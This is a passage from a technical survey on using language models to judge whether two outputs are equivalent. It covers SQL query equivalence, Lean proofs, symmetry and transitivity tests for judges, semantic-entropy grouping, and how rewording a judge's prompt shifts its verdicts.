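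In *LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023), Zhao, Chen and colleagues asked models to judge whether two SQL queries are equivalent under two criteria. The strict criterion requires the queries to return the same results on every database. The loose one requires only that the results give the user the same practical information, even if their format or level of detail differs.

A well-known database error shows how the strict and loose criteria differ. Suppose a company wants to list every part whose number in stock equals its number of early shipments. One query counts the early shipments of each part. A second query first builds a table of shipment counts and then matches the parts against it. If a part has no stock and no shipments, the first query lists it because both numbers are zero, but the second omits it because the part isn't in the table. The queries fail the strict criterion, but Zhao and colleagues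 consider them equivalent under the loose one.

The team designed a prompting method for each criterion. The strict method, Miniature & Mull, tells the model to invent a small database, work out what each query would return, and then change the database to look for a difference. The loose method, Explain & Compare, tells the model to explain both queries and decide whether their logic differs significantly.

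With Miniature & Mull and no worked examples, GPT-4o was right on 84% of 232 equivalent pairs and 86% of 180 non-equivalent pairs. Simply telling it to reason step by step gave 81% and 85%, so Miniature & Mull added little. It helped GPT-3.5 far more, raising its accuracy on equivalent pairs from 53% to 85%, but GPT-3.5 was right on only 67% of the non-equivalent pairs. GPT-3.5 often miscalculated what a query would return, and sometimes judged two identical results to be different.

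Singh and Bedathur (2024) call the metric in that work "potentially misleading" in *Exploring the Use of LLMs for SQL Equivalence Checking*. They score equivalent and non-equivalent pairs separately and take the geometric mean of the two accuracies (the square root of their product), so a judge that always answers yes scores zero.

With a basic prompt, Code Llama-13B almost always answered yes. It was right on 99.1% of the same 232 equivalent pairs. On another test set, it accepted every equivalent pair but recognised only 0.5% of the non-equivalent ones. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 correctly judged 87.3% of the equivalent pairs in that set and 66.7% of the non-equivalent ones.

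Singh and Bedathur also collected students' answers to five questions from a university database course and paired them with the instructors' queries. GPT-4 was right on 71.0% of the equivalent pairs and 45.8% of the others. It either accepted the students' wrong answers or reached no clear verdict in more than half of the non-equivalent pairs. The other models did worse on the wrong answers. Even these labels fall short of the strict criterion, because the researchers obtained them by running the queries on test databases, and a pair labelled equivalent could still differ on an untested database.

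*Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The researchers wrote 80 equivalent and 80 non-equivalent pairs of SQL queries. Their first system, which used GPT-4o, correctly judged 61.25% of the equivalent pairs and 90% of the non-equivalent ones. Adding Miniature & Mull and a step that rewrites nested queries raised accuracy to 95% on equivalent pairs but lowered it to 83.75% on non-equivalent ones.

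Whether that is an improvement depends on the mix of pairs. The gain of 33.75 points on equivalent pairs outweighs the loss of 6.25 points on the others when more than about 16% of pairs are equivalent. It also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Zeng and colleagues argue that rejecting a useful query may hurt a business user more than accepting one with a minor flaw. They therefore also define a "weak" equivalence, which accepts queries that will most likely return the same results on the databases people actually use.

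With criteria this loose, deciding whether two queries are equivalent again depends on human opinion. Zhao and colleagues asked at least three SQL experts to label 70 pairs and took the majority view. GPT-4o matched the majority on 78.6% of the pairs when its prompt included five worked examples, while execution match did so on 40%. But these pairs were contested, like those in VerifyBench-Hard, because a model and execution match had disagreed on each one. Across all the queries from three text-to-SQL systems, GPT-4o and execution match agreed 83% to 90% of the time.

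The experts sometimes disagreed. In one pair, both queries looked up an airport's city and country, but the first searched for an airport named "Alton" and the second for an airport with the code "Alton". Two experts rejected the pair, and one accepted it because both queries had the same purpose. The five worked examples set a lenient standard, since one treated a query for players' birth countries as equivalent to a query for their birth cities. Such lenient judges raise scores. One system scored 70.1% under execution match, 76.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 86.8% with GPT-3.5.

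### Proving two mathematical statements equivalent

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs that a computer can check. Language models now translate large amounts of ordinary mathematics into Lean. Lean can check whether a proof establishes the translated statement, but not whether that statement means the same as the original theorem. A translation might omit a condition or make a much weaker claim.

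If experts have already written a trusted Lean version, it can serve as the reference. The natural test is to derive the candidate and the reference from each other. If Lean accepts both proofs, the statements are logically equivalent.

Logical equivalence is a weak standard, because any two statements provable from Lean's library are logically equivalent, however unrelated they are. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". To prove that either implies the other, one can ignore the premise and prove the conclusion directly. Better automated provers make the problem worse, because they can prove more statements outright.

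Earlier methods try to block this shortcut by limiting the proof search. BEq, which Qi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches the library and then lets a language model use only eleven kinds of proof command. It also checks that the proof names the assumed statement. BEq+, from Auguste Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the model with a fixed list of strategies, so the same pair always gets the same verdict.

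A proof can mention a statement without depending on it. In one pair that BEq+ wrongly accepted, the reference statement is that two closed sets (sets that contain their own boundaries) with no point in common each fit inside an open region that does not overlap the other's. The candidate is only that two closed sets with an empty intersection have no point in common, which is true by definition. The script for the proof from candidate to reference mentions the candidate, but a library theorem alone proves the reference. The proof that Lean finally checks does not contain the candidate.

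SemantEq therefore limits what a valid proof may do. One statement must turn into the other through a chain of four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as changing "A and B" to "B and A"
- rewriting an expression with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
- changing variables, such as replacing a natural number with a non-negative integer
- weakening a statement, such as reducing "A and B" to "A"

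Weakening loses information, so the method requires a separate chain in each direction. A program searches for the chains without using a language model. It also reruns each proof without the assumed statement and rejects any that still work.

The team compared SemantEq with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from an existing benchmark. Under the published labels, SemantEq accepted none of the 832 non-equivalent pairs and BEq+ accepted eight. The team then reviewed the pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 of those labels. Under the new labels, SemantEq rejected 34.4% of the equivalent pairs and BEq+ rejected 38.2%.

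BEq+ did much worse on 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to test the safeguards, accepting 54 of them, while SemantEq accepted none. Half of the pairs came from the benchmark and included all ten that BEq+ was known to accept wrongly. The team wrote the other half to exploit the shortcut. In 18 pairs, it added an easily proved claim to a real statement, such as adding "2 + 2 = 4" to a theorem about the square root of 2, and BEq+ accepted all 18. BEq+ also accepted 13 of 14 pairs that matched a statement with an unrelated true fact. The 54% rate therefore applies to difficult cases, and on the full benchmark with the revised labels, the false positive rate of BEq+ was about 1%.

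### Language models as provers and judges of formal statements

A language model can find proofs that a fixed search misses. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, 511 pairs of statements and asked it to prove each statement in a pair from the other. By the team's labels, 407 pairs were equivalent and 104 were not. Lean accepted the model's proofs in both directions for 45 of the non-equivalent pairs when the prompt asked for any valid proof, and for 43 when it asked for the shortest one. A checker that relied on Lean alone would have had a false positive rate above 40% with either prompt.

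The team then used a second SemantEq program to check whether the model's proofs followed the permitted steps. When the model was prompted for faithful proofs, the program accepted its proofs for 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81%), compared with 266 for the search without a model. The program accepted no proofs for the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt.

That last result is partly circular. The benchmark originally labelled these pairs equivalent, and the team reconsidered 88 of the labels because its own programs had not accepted those pairs. People made every final decision, but a pair that the programs wrongly accepted would have been less likely to be reviewed. The zero false positives under the published labels are better evidence, although they concern only the search without a model.

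All of these methods need a trusted reference. Without one, a language model has to compare the Lean statement with the original text. Some systems translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and ask a model whether the two versions agree. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Yousefzadeh and Cao found large disagreements in 2025 between such a judge and manual review on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal language. They also cite *Beyond Compilation*, a 2026 study by Ke Zhang and colleagues that combined several models' judgments with human checks. It found that many statements Lean accepts as well formed are not faithful to the original.

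### When a test or a proof can replace the judge

Under a strict criterion, a test that finds a difference proves that the two outputs are not equivalent, so no judge is needed. Tests that find no difference prove equivalence only if they cover every input, which is possible for a function with two yes-or-no inputs (four cases) but not for a query that must work on any database. When tests can't cover every input, a proof can still show equivalence, provided that it also rules out shortcuts like those that misled BEq+. Failure to find a proof is weak evidence of a difference, given the high false negative rates in Lean.

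A language model can still help by producing evidence for a program to check. To show that two queries differ, it can propose a database on which they should return different results, and running the queries on that database will show whether they do. To show that two Lean statements are equivalent, it can write the proofs for Lean to check. Mistakes in the model's reasoning then matter less, because the verdict depends on the evidence once it has been checked.

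Tests and proofs can't replace a judge when the criterion depends on what a user would find useful, as in the "Alton" example. They are also of limited use when the available tools can't process the material. SQLSolver, the most capable formal checker in Singh and Bedathur's comparison, could process 412 of 574 pairs from a standard benchmark but only 151 of 499 pairs from students. GPT-4 was right on 82% of the student pairs that SQLSolver could process and 52% of those it couldn't.

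## Does the judge contradict itself when outputs are swapped or compared in chains?

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts against each other even when no test or proof can settle whether a verdict is right. If the criterion is symmetric and a judge accepts the pair (A, B) but rejects (B, A), one verdict must be wrong. In a closely related test, models contradicted themselves on about one pair in ten. Contradictions among three or more outputs are harder to interpret, because they can occur under some widely used criteria even when every verdict is correct.

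### Swapping the two outputs

*Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat contradiction as symmetric, meaning that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Three people each wrote a contradicting sentence for each of 31 sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. When models judged these 93 pairs in both orders, 49 contradictions were not symmetric. The paper gives the total number of pairs as both 495 and five times 93 (465), so the rate was either 9.9% or 10.5%.

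The models date from 2023 and 2024. The team ran each prompt only once, so some of the reversals may be random variation that would also appear if the same prompt were run twice. The models did much better when the team paired a sentence with itself, failing to classify it as following from itself in only 3 of 2,312 cases.

BERT, an early language model, was far less consistent when *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested it on pairs of image captions. When BERT found a contradiction in one order, it gave a different verdict in the other about 60% of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one from de Paiva and colleagues, because the captions were random pairs on the same topic, while de Paiva and colleagues used sentences that people had written to contradict each other.

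People also respond to order when they judge similarity. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati found that people rate two countries as more similar when the less prominent one comes first, so North Korea seems more like China than China seems like North Korea. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with eight models, which scored 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. Every model showed some asymmetry, but in most settings it was not statistically significant. Significant effects appeared with the neutral question "how similar are A and B?" as well as with "is A similar to B?", so neutral wording doesn't guarantee symmetry. When both orders appeared in the same prompt, GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models always gave them equal scores, so a swap test needs a separate prompt for each order.

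Average scores can also hide reversals. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) compared 8,100 pairs of sentences that use the word "just" in various senses, and no model's mean score differed by more than 0.039 between the two orders. But the mean stays the same if ten pairs change from yes to no after a swap and ten others change from no to yes, so a swap test should count the individual pairs that change.

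### Order effects when choosing the better output

Much larger order effects appear when a judge picks the better of two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and measured how often the verdict failed to reverse accordingly. The rate was 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

These rates can't be applied to equivalence judges, because a judge that always prefers the first answer contradicts itself on every swap, while an equivalence judge that always answers yes never does. Some models come close to always preferring the first answer. In *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of Quebec French in which models choose between two sentences, three of the models were right in exactly one order on 79% to 84% of the pairs, mostly because they kept choosing the sentence labelled A. A Llama model rarely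 chose A, but it was wrong in both orders on 45% of the pairs.

### How semantic entropy groups answers

Many methods compare more than two outputs. Semantic entropy, for example, is a measure of uncertainty that Kuhn and colleagues calculate from a model's sampled answers. The first answer starts a group. A classifier then compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two answers imply each other, given the question, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.

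Checking both directions makes the comparison symmetric, since swapping the outputs only changes which direction is checked first. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) kept this procedure but used GPT-3.5 in place of the classifier. They also introduced a simpler version of the entropy, which treats each group's share of the sampled answers as that group's probability.

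Comparing each answer with only the first member of a group assumes that equivalence is transitive. Kuhn and colleagues concede in an appendix that their relation is not strictly transitive, because the classifier makes mistakes and sometimes accepts pairs that are only nearly equivalent. The order of the answers may therefore affect the groups. They noticed no problem when they inspected the results, and the classifier was right on 93% and about 95% of hand-labelled samples from two question sets. But its accuracy fell to 61% when they made the sampling of answers much more random, because many of the answers were nonsense.

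### When the criterion causes the contradiction

The order in which answers are compared can change the entropy even if the judge makes no mistakes, because a numerical tolerance isn't transitive. Suppose two numbers match if they differ by no more than 0.05, and a model gives the answers 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08. Then 1.04 matches both of the other answers, but they don't match each other.

If 1.04 comes first, both other answers match it and join its group. All three answers are then in one group, and the entropy is 0. If 1.00 comes first, 1.04 joins it, but 1.08 is too far from 1.00 and starts a second group. The groups hold two thirds and one third of the answers, so the entropy is

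−(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3) ≈ 0.64 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The same three answers make the model look completely certain or quite unsure, even though every verdict follows the criterion.

Other ways of grouping remove the dependence on order but have their own drawbacks. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers about images, puts all answers connected by a chain of matches into one group. Another option is to change the criterion by rounding every number to one decimal place before comparing. The table shows the groups each approach produces.

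| Order of arrival | Compare with first member | Merge all linked answers | Round to one decimal place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04, 1.00, 1.08 | All together | All together | 1.00 and 1.04; 1.08 |
| 1.00, 1.04, 1.08 | 1.00 and 1.04; 1.08 | All together | 1.00 and 1.04; 1.08 |
| 1.08, 1.04, 1.00 | 1.04 and 1.08; 1.00 | All together | 1.00 and 1.04; 1.08 |

If a judge accepts numbers within a small tolerance of each other, merging all linked answers can group very different numbers, since a series of small steps connects 1.00 to 2.00. Rounding to one decimal place is transitive, but it separates 1.04 from 1.06 and groups 0.96 with 1.04, which are further apart. The science olympiad prompt that Iwase and colleagues used accepts an answer "within 1 decimal place rounding" of the reference and gives 6.69 and 6.7 as an example. A judge could read this as either a tolerance or an instruction to round,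 and only the second is transitive.

Merging also increases the effect of a single mistake. Suppose five sampled answers are "Paris" and five are "Lyon", so the correct entropy is 0.69. If the judge wrongly matches one "Paris" with one "Lyon", merging linked answers puts all ten in one group and lowers the entropy to 0. Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group would put just one answer in the wrong group, and the entropy would be 0.67. *HEDGE* includes a filter for contradictions to prevent some of these merges. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups factual claims, lets a claim join a group if it matches any one member, then runs a second program to break up the larger groups.

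Criteria for ordinary language can have the same problem. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some sampled answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) accepts a match if either answer implies the other, which would fix this case. But then "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other.

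### When the judge causes the contradiction

If the criterion is transitive, such as "exactly the same numerical value", and the judge matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong. The pattern does not show which one, because the judge may have wrongly accepted either of the first two pairs or wrongly rejected the third.

Researchers who match database records use this reasoning to find mistakes, since describing the same person, company or product is a transitive relation. *TransClean* (2025) looks for pairs of records that a chain of matches connects but the matching model does not match directly, and uses these conflicts to find false positives. *Ground Truth Inference for Weakly Supervised Entity Matching* (2022) found the same kind of conflict in the official labels of 6 out of 30 datasets.

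Under the 0.05 tolerance, a judge that accepts all three pairs of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 is consistent but wrong about 1.00 and 1.08, which differ by 0.08. To measure the judge's contradictions, researchers must first work out which verdicts the criterion requires and then count how many of the judge's verdicts differ.

The practical effect of order can be small. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses a language model to group samples of code that do the same thing, then scores how likely the code is to be correct. For two code-writing models and two programming languages, it took 100 problems each and shuffled the ten samples for each problem ten times. Scores from different runs correlated above 0.94 in 10 of 12 settings and above 0.82 in the other two. One of the three scores averages the verdicts on all pairs without forming groups, so order can't affect it, and any change in it between runs came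 from random variation in the judge.

### What consistency can reveal without labels

Consistency tests take little work because nobody has to decide the right answer, and they can show the minimum number of errors a judge makes. Suppose the criterion is symmetric and a judge changes its verdict on 10% of pairs when the outputs are swapped. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all the verdicts are wrong.

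These tests can't set an upper limit on a judge's error rate. A judge that always answers yes is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it passes every test. So does a judge that calls two outputs equivalent whenever they have the same number of letters. A judge that always answers no fails only the test that pairs an output with itself.

A judge can also look consistent because the tests rarely apply to it. In an example from Li, Gupta and colleagues, "John is on a train to Berlin" implies that he is travelling there, which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence should contradict the last. This rule tests a model only if the model labels the first pair as an implication and the second as a contradiction. The team therefore reports two violation rates. Across several such rules, BERT's violations made up 4.5% of all cases and about 15% of the cases where a rule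 applied.

Inconsistency can still help people decide which verdicts to check. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. They calculated a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreements and, where available, how their verdicts responded to changes such as swapping the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of all items, but on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. All the judges chose the wrong reply on one item, but it got a high risk score because their verdicts were unusually sensitive to the swap. It is uncertain how well this would work for equivalence judges, since swapping the outputs would not reveal a bias towards yes.

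### Comparing a judge's groups with human groups

Checking whether a judge's groups are correct requires human labels. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Lamb and colleagues in which model judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most errors came from putting wordy refusals to answer in separate groups. Such splits make the answering model look less certain than it is, while wrongly merging different answers makes it look more certain.

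*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a harder kind of material, answers from models that describe images. Qwen2.5 judges scored lists of five answers by how many agreed in meaning. Two experts scored 100 of the same lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judges matched the experts' score exactly on 66% of these lists and came within one point on 91%. An error of one point matters because the system reports the score as a confidence level out of five. The comparison also can't show whether the judges grouped the answers correctly, since different groupings can have the same score.

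*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measured how well different ways of grouping outputs agreed with a human rater. Groups formed by checking entailment with a language model scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on several measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Groups based on a simpler numerical measure of similarity scored between 0.60 and 0.88, so the language model had no clear advantage.

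A judge can also sort all the answers in a single prompt. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) recommends showing a model several database records together, because whether two records match can depend on the others. If the judge returns a list of separate groups, its verdicts are automatically symmetric and transitive, but grouping also removes the contradictions that might have exposed a mistake. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) has Gemini Pro group six outputs at a time and uses a model from another company as a check, but has not yet compared the results with human ratings. In a separate part of that work, two model judges compared the content of selected dialogue outputs and agreed with a kappa of only 0.38.

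## How much does the wording of the criterion change the verdict?

Rewording an instruction without changing what it asks affects scores from 1 to 5 much more than yes-or-no verdicts. In a test of 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question and 18 points on a five-point scale. Changing the criterion itself, with a longer or stricter instruction, can greatly increase the number of correct answers that the judge rejects while leaving average accuracy almost the same.

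Rewording a criterion can easily change it by accident. "Do these answers match?" and "Are these answers the same?" require the same decision, so if a judge's verdict changes between them, one verdict is wrong. But "Do these answers match, and is the working sound?" adds a condition, so the verdict should change from yes to no if a candidate has the right answer but faulty working.

### Separating wording from noise

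A judge may give different verdicts even when researchers run the identical prompt twice, because models choose their words partly at random. A changed verdict after rewording therefore doesn't prove that the wording caused it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, allow for this by measuring two things. Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt stays the same. Paraphrase agreement is how often it gives the same verdict when the researchers reword the instruction. The effect of rewording is the difference:

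effect of rewording = paraphrase agreement − repeat agreement

If a judge repeats its verdict on 98 of 100 items under the original wording but keeps it on only 92 under the new wording, the change in wording reduces its consistency by 6 percentage points.

This subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs and always give the same verdict on 90 of them. On the other ten, the steady judge always answers yes under the first wording and always no under the second. The noisy judge answers yes 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second.

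On each of these ten pairs, two runs of the noisy judge agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 if they use the same wording, and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they use different wordings.

| | Steady judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 100% | 95.8% |
| Paraphrase agreement | 90% | 94.2% |
| Effect of rewording | −10 points | −1.6 points |

The new wording reversed both judges' leanings on the same ten pairs, but the measured effect was one-sixth as large for the noisy judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a judge whose repeat agreement on a task is below 90%. That rule excludes only the noisiest judges, since the noisy judge in this example would pass it.

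The team saw the same problem when it called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then ran it inside an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty. When the model rated summaries for coherence, the harness lowered its repeat agreement from 99.8% to 68.4% and its paraphrase agreement from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the difference between the two rates, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the model became less consistent on both measures.

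A badly designed instruction can also create false contradictions, as it did in the first version of the benchmark, which the team withdrew. In most of its factuality instructions, "yes" meant that a statement was accurate, but in one it meant that the response contained errors. A judge that answered both correctly gave opposite labels, and the benchmark counted this as a contradiction. The apparent rate of reversals was almost identical for every judge, which showed that the instruction was at fault. A test of equivalence judges would have the same flaw if it mixed "Are these the same?" with "Do these differ?" and compared the raw answers.

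### How much agreement rewording costs

The current version of JudgeSense has 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets. Each judge evaluated every item under two of five instructions for the task, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The 25 judges included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several Qwen and Llama models, but no OpenAI model.

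| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

None of the tasks requires the judge to decide whether two outputs are equivalent. The closest task is judging whether a statement is correct, because the verdict is yes or no, but the judge has no reference to check the statement against.

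The averages also hide large differences between judges. On the factuality task, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points when the criterion was reworded, while Llama 3 8B lost 11.4. Larger models did not always lose less. Qwen3-32B lost 4.4 points, compared with 4.2 for Qwen3-14B and 6.0 for Qwen3-8B. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so the team also ran an analysis that did not count them as independent evidence. In that analysis, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect the team considered meaningful.

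Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A small change in a judge's assessment can easily move it from one score to the next on a five-point scale, whereas a yes-or-no verdict has only one boundary. A yes-or-no format can also hide a change, because a judge still answers yes when its confidence falls from near certainty to just above the boundary.

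### Rewording a comparison with a reference

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks that are much closer to equivalence judging. In one, the judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer and rates its correctness from 1 to 5. In the other, it rates how much of the reference's information a chatbot reply conveys, with 5 meaning that the two are semantically equivalent. The full study, which also covered tasks without a reference, combined 33 pairings of dataset and task with five judges and five wordings of each instruction, for 825 conditions. One wording was the original, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four.

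The team measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 when the team ran a fixed prompt five times, but across the five wordings it averaged 0.47 for answer correctness and 0.39 for content equivalence.

| Judge | Answer correctness | Content equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.54 |
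| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.39 |

When judging answer correctness, gpt-oss-120b was almost as consistent across wordings as judges were with an unchanged prompt. When judging content equivalence, it was less consistent than three of the other four judges. So a judge that is consistent on one criterion may not be consistent on another.

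These figures probably overstate how often rewording would change a yes-or-no verdict on equivalence. Fleiss' kappa treats a change from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement, just like a change from 1 to 5. In JudgeSense, most disagreements about coherence were by one point. Many benchmarks would count both a 4 and a 5 as correct, so a change between them would not affect the result.

The yes-or-no tasks in Prompt Lottery seem to support this. The original instruction gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time, but kappa was only between 0.26 and 0.39. This can happen if one verdict was much more common than the other, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which would then be high. However, the tasks were to judge whether a chatbot's reply was, for example, interesting or understandable, so they are only indirect evidence about equivalence.

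The five wordings also did not always mean quite the same thing. When Subasic and colleagues had people rate whether pairs of instructions required the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. This may be because the printed instructions define the scale differently. For content equivalence, one defines a score of 3 as "moderate overlap" and another as about half of the reference's information, while the other three define only 1 and 5. If a candidate conveys two of the reference's five facts, a judge could reasonably give it different scores under different wordings.

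The correctness instructions differ too. Four require that the answer not contradict the reference. The fifth mentions contradiction only in its definition of the lowest score, whereas the original allows some contradictory answers to receive a 2. Some of the score changes may therefore be correct responses to a changed criterion.

The comparison with a fixed prompt also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The kappa of 0.89 came from runs at a temperature near zero. At 0.7, a more typical setting for chatbots, the kappa for a fixed prompt was 0.39. Rerunning a judge at 0.7 can therefore reduce consistency as much as rewording its instruction at a temperature near zero.

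Ten human annotators rated 650 items with the reworded instructions, and their kappa was 0.80. This suggests that rewording affects people less than it affects the judges, but the paper rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison may not be exact. Neither study measured yes-or-no verdicts on equivalence, but the 5.7-point loss on factuality is probably a better guide to how rewording would affect them than the fall in kappa.

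### How a few words change which pairs match

Even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will give different verdicts under different criteria. The rules for comparing numbers in Iwase et al. and Chandak et al. show how easily this can happen.

| Reference | Candidate | Same value | Within 1% | One-decimal rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6.69 | 6.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
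| 250 | 251 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |

The two lenient rules accept different pairs. A percentage tolerance allows a larger absolute error as the numbers grow, while rounding to one decimal place allows a large percentage error when the numbers are small. Neither rule is always stricter, so switching a benchmark from one to the other could raise one system's score and lower another's.

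Criteria for ordinary language have the same problem. Suppose a judge is told to accept a candidate that "matches, implies or covers" the reference. "Matches" would admit "NYC" for "New York City". "Implies" would also admit "Labrador" for the reference "dog", because every Labrador is a dog. "Covers" could mean that the candidate contains all of the reference's information, which adds little to "implies", or that it names a broader category, which would admit "dog" for the reference "Labrador", a pair that Chandak and colleagues reject.

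The correctness instructions in Prompt Lottery require a candidate to include all of the reference's key information, especially numbers and dates, but allow extra details. The candidate "1 October 1998" therefore meets the criterion when the reference is "1998", but fails it when the two are swapped. A criterion that required only that the dates be consistent would accept both pairs, much as the loose criterion for SQL queries accepts pairs that the strict one rejects.

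### Detailed prompts and the direction of errors

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten recent models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was correct.

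Average accuracy was 96.5%, and every design scored between 92.7% and 98.3%. But the verdicts counted as correct came partly from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, which settled 553 of the 600 answers. People decided the other 47, and on those the judges' accuracy was 64.4%. Under the 90% rule, if nearly all the judges made the same mistake, it was counted as correct, and Kohli's panel showed that even unanimous judges can be wrong.

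The shortest prompt gave only a minimal instruction. The longest added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%, but the leniency share, which is the proportion of errors that are false positives, fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. This share can fall either because the judge accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more correct ones. Multiplying each share by the published number of errors shows how much each change contributed. The table gives the resulting counts for five of the judges and for all ten together.

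| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, shortest prompt | Wrong answers accepted, longest prompt | Correct answers rejected, shortest prompt | Correct answers rejected, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten judges | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |

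Across all ten judges, the longest prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra's leniency share fell from 71% to 28%, but it accepted as many wrong answers as before, so it had not become better at detecting them.

The longest prompt also changed the criterion. After checking that the answer matches the reference, the judge must verify that the reasoning is sound, and a single critical error makes the whole response incorrect. A response that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out would be correct if the criterion were "same final answer", but incorrect under the longest prompt.

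In some of the 226 wrong rejections, the judge may therefore have been following its instructions. The study can't identify which ones, because it scored all three prompts against the same correct verdicts. For a benchmark that compares only final answers, the prompt should leave out the rule about reasoning.

The model mattered more than the prompt. On average, changing the prompt altered 2.5% of the verdicts, and changing the model altered 4.1%. On the 47 disputed answers, the figures were 17.5% and 36.5%. With every prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted far more wrong answers than the other judges did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may favour answers from another Google model. Changing the reasoning effort had little effect on accuracy or on the leniency share.

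The same prompt change can also move two judges' scores in opposite directions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) had four older open-weight models rate texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's ratings by an average of 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The models rated quality, not equivalence, but the result is a reason to retest a prompt whenever the judge changes.

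### Strict and lenient graders

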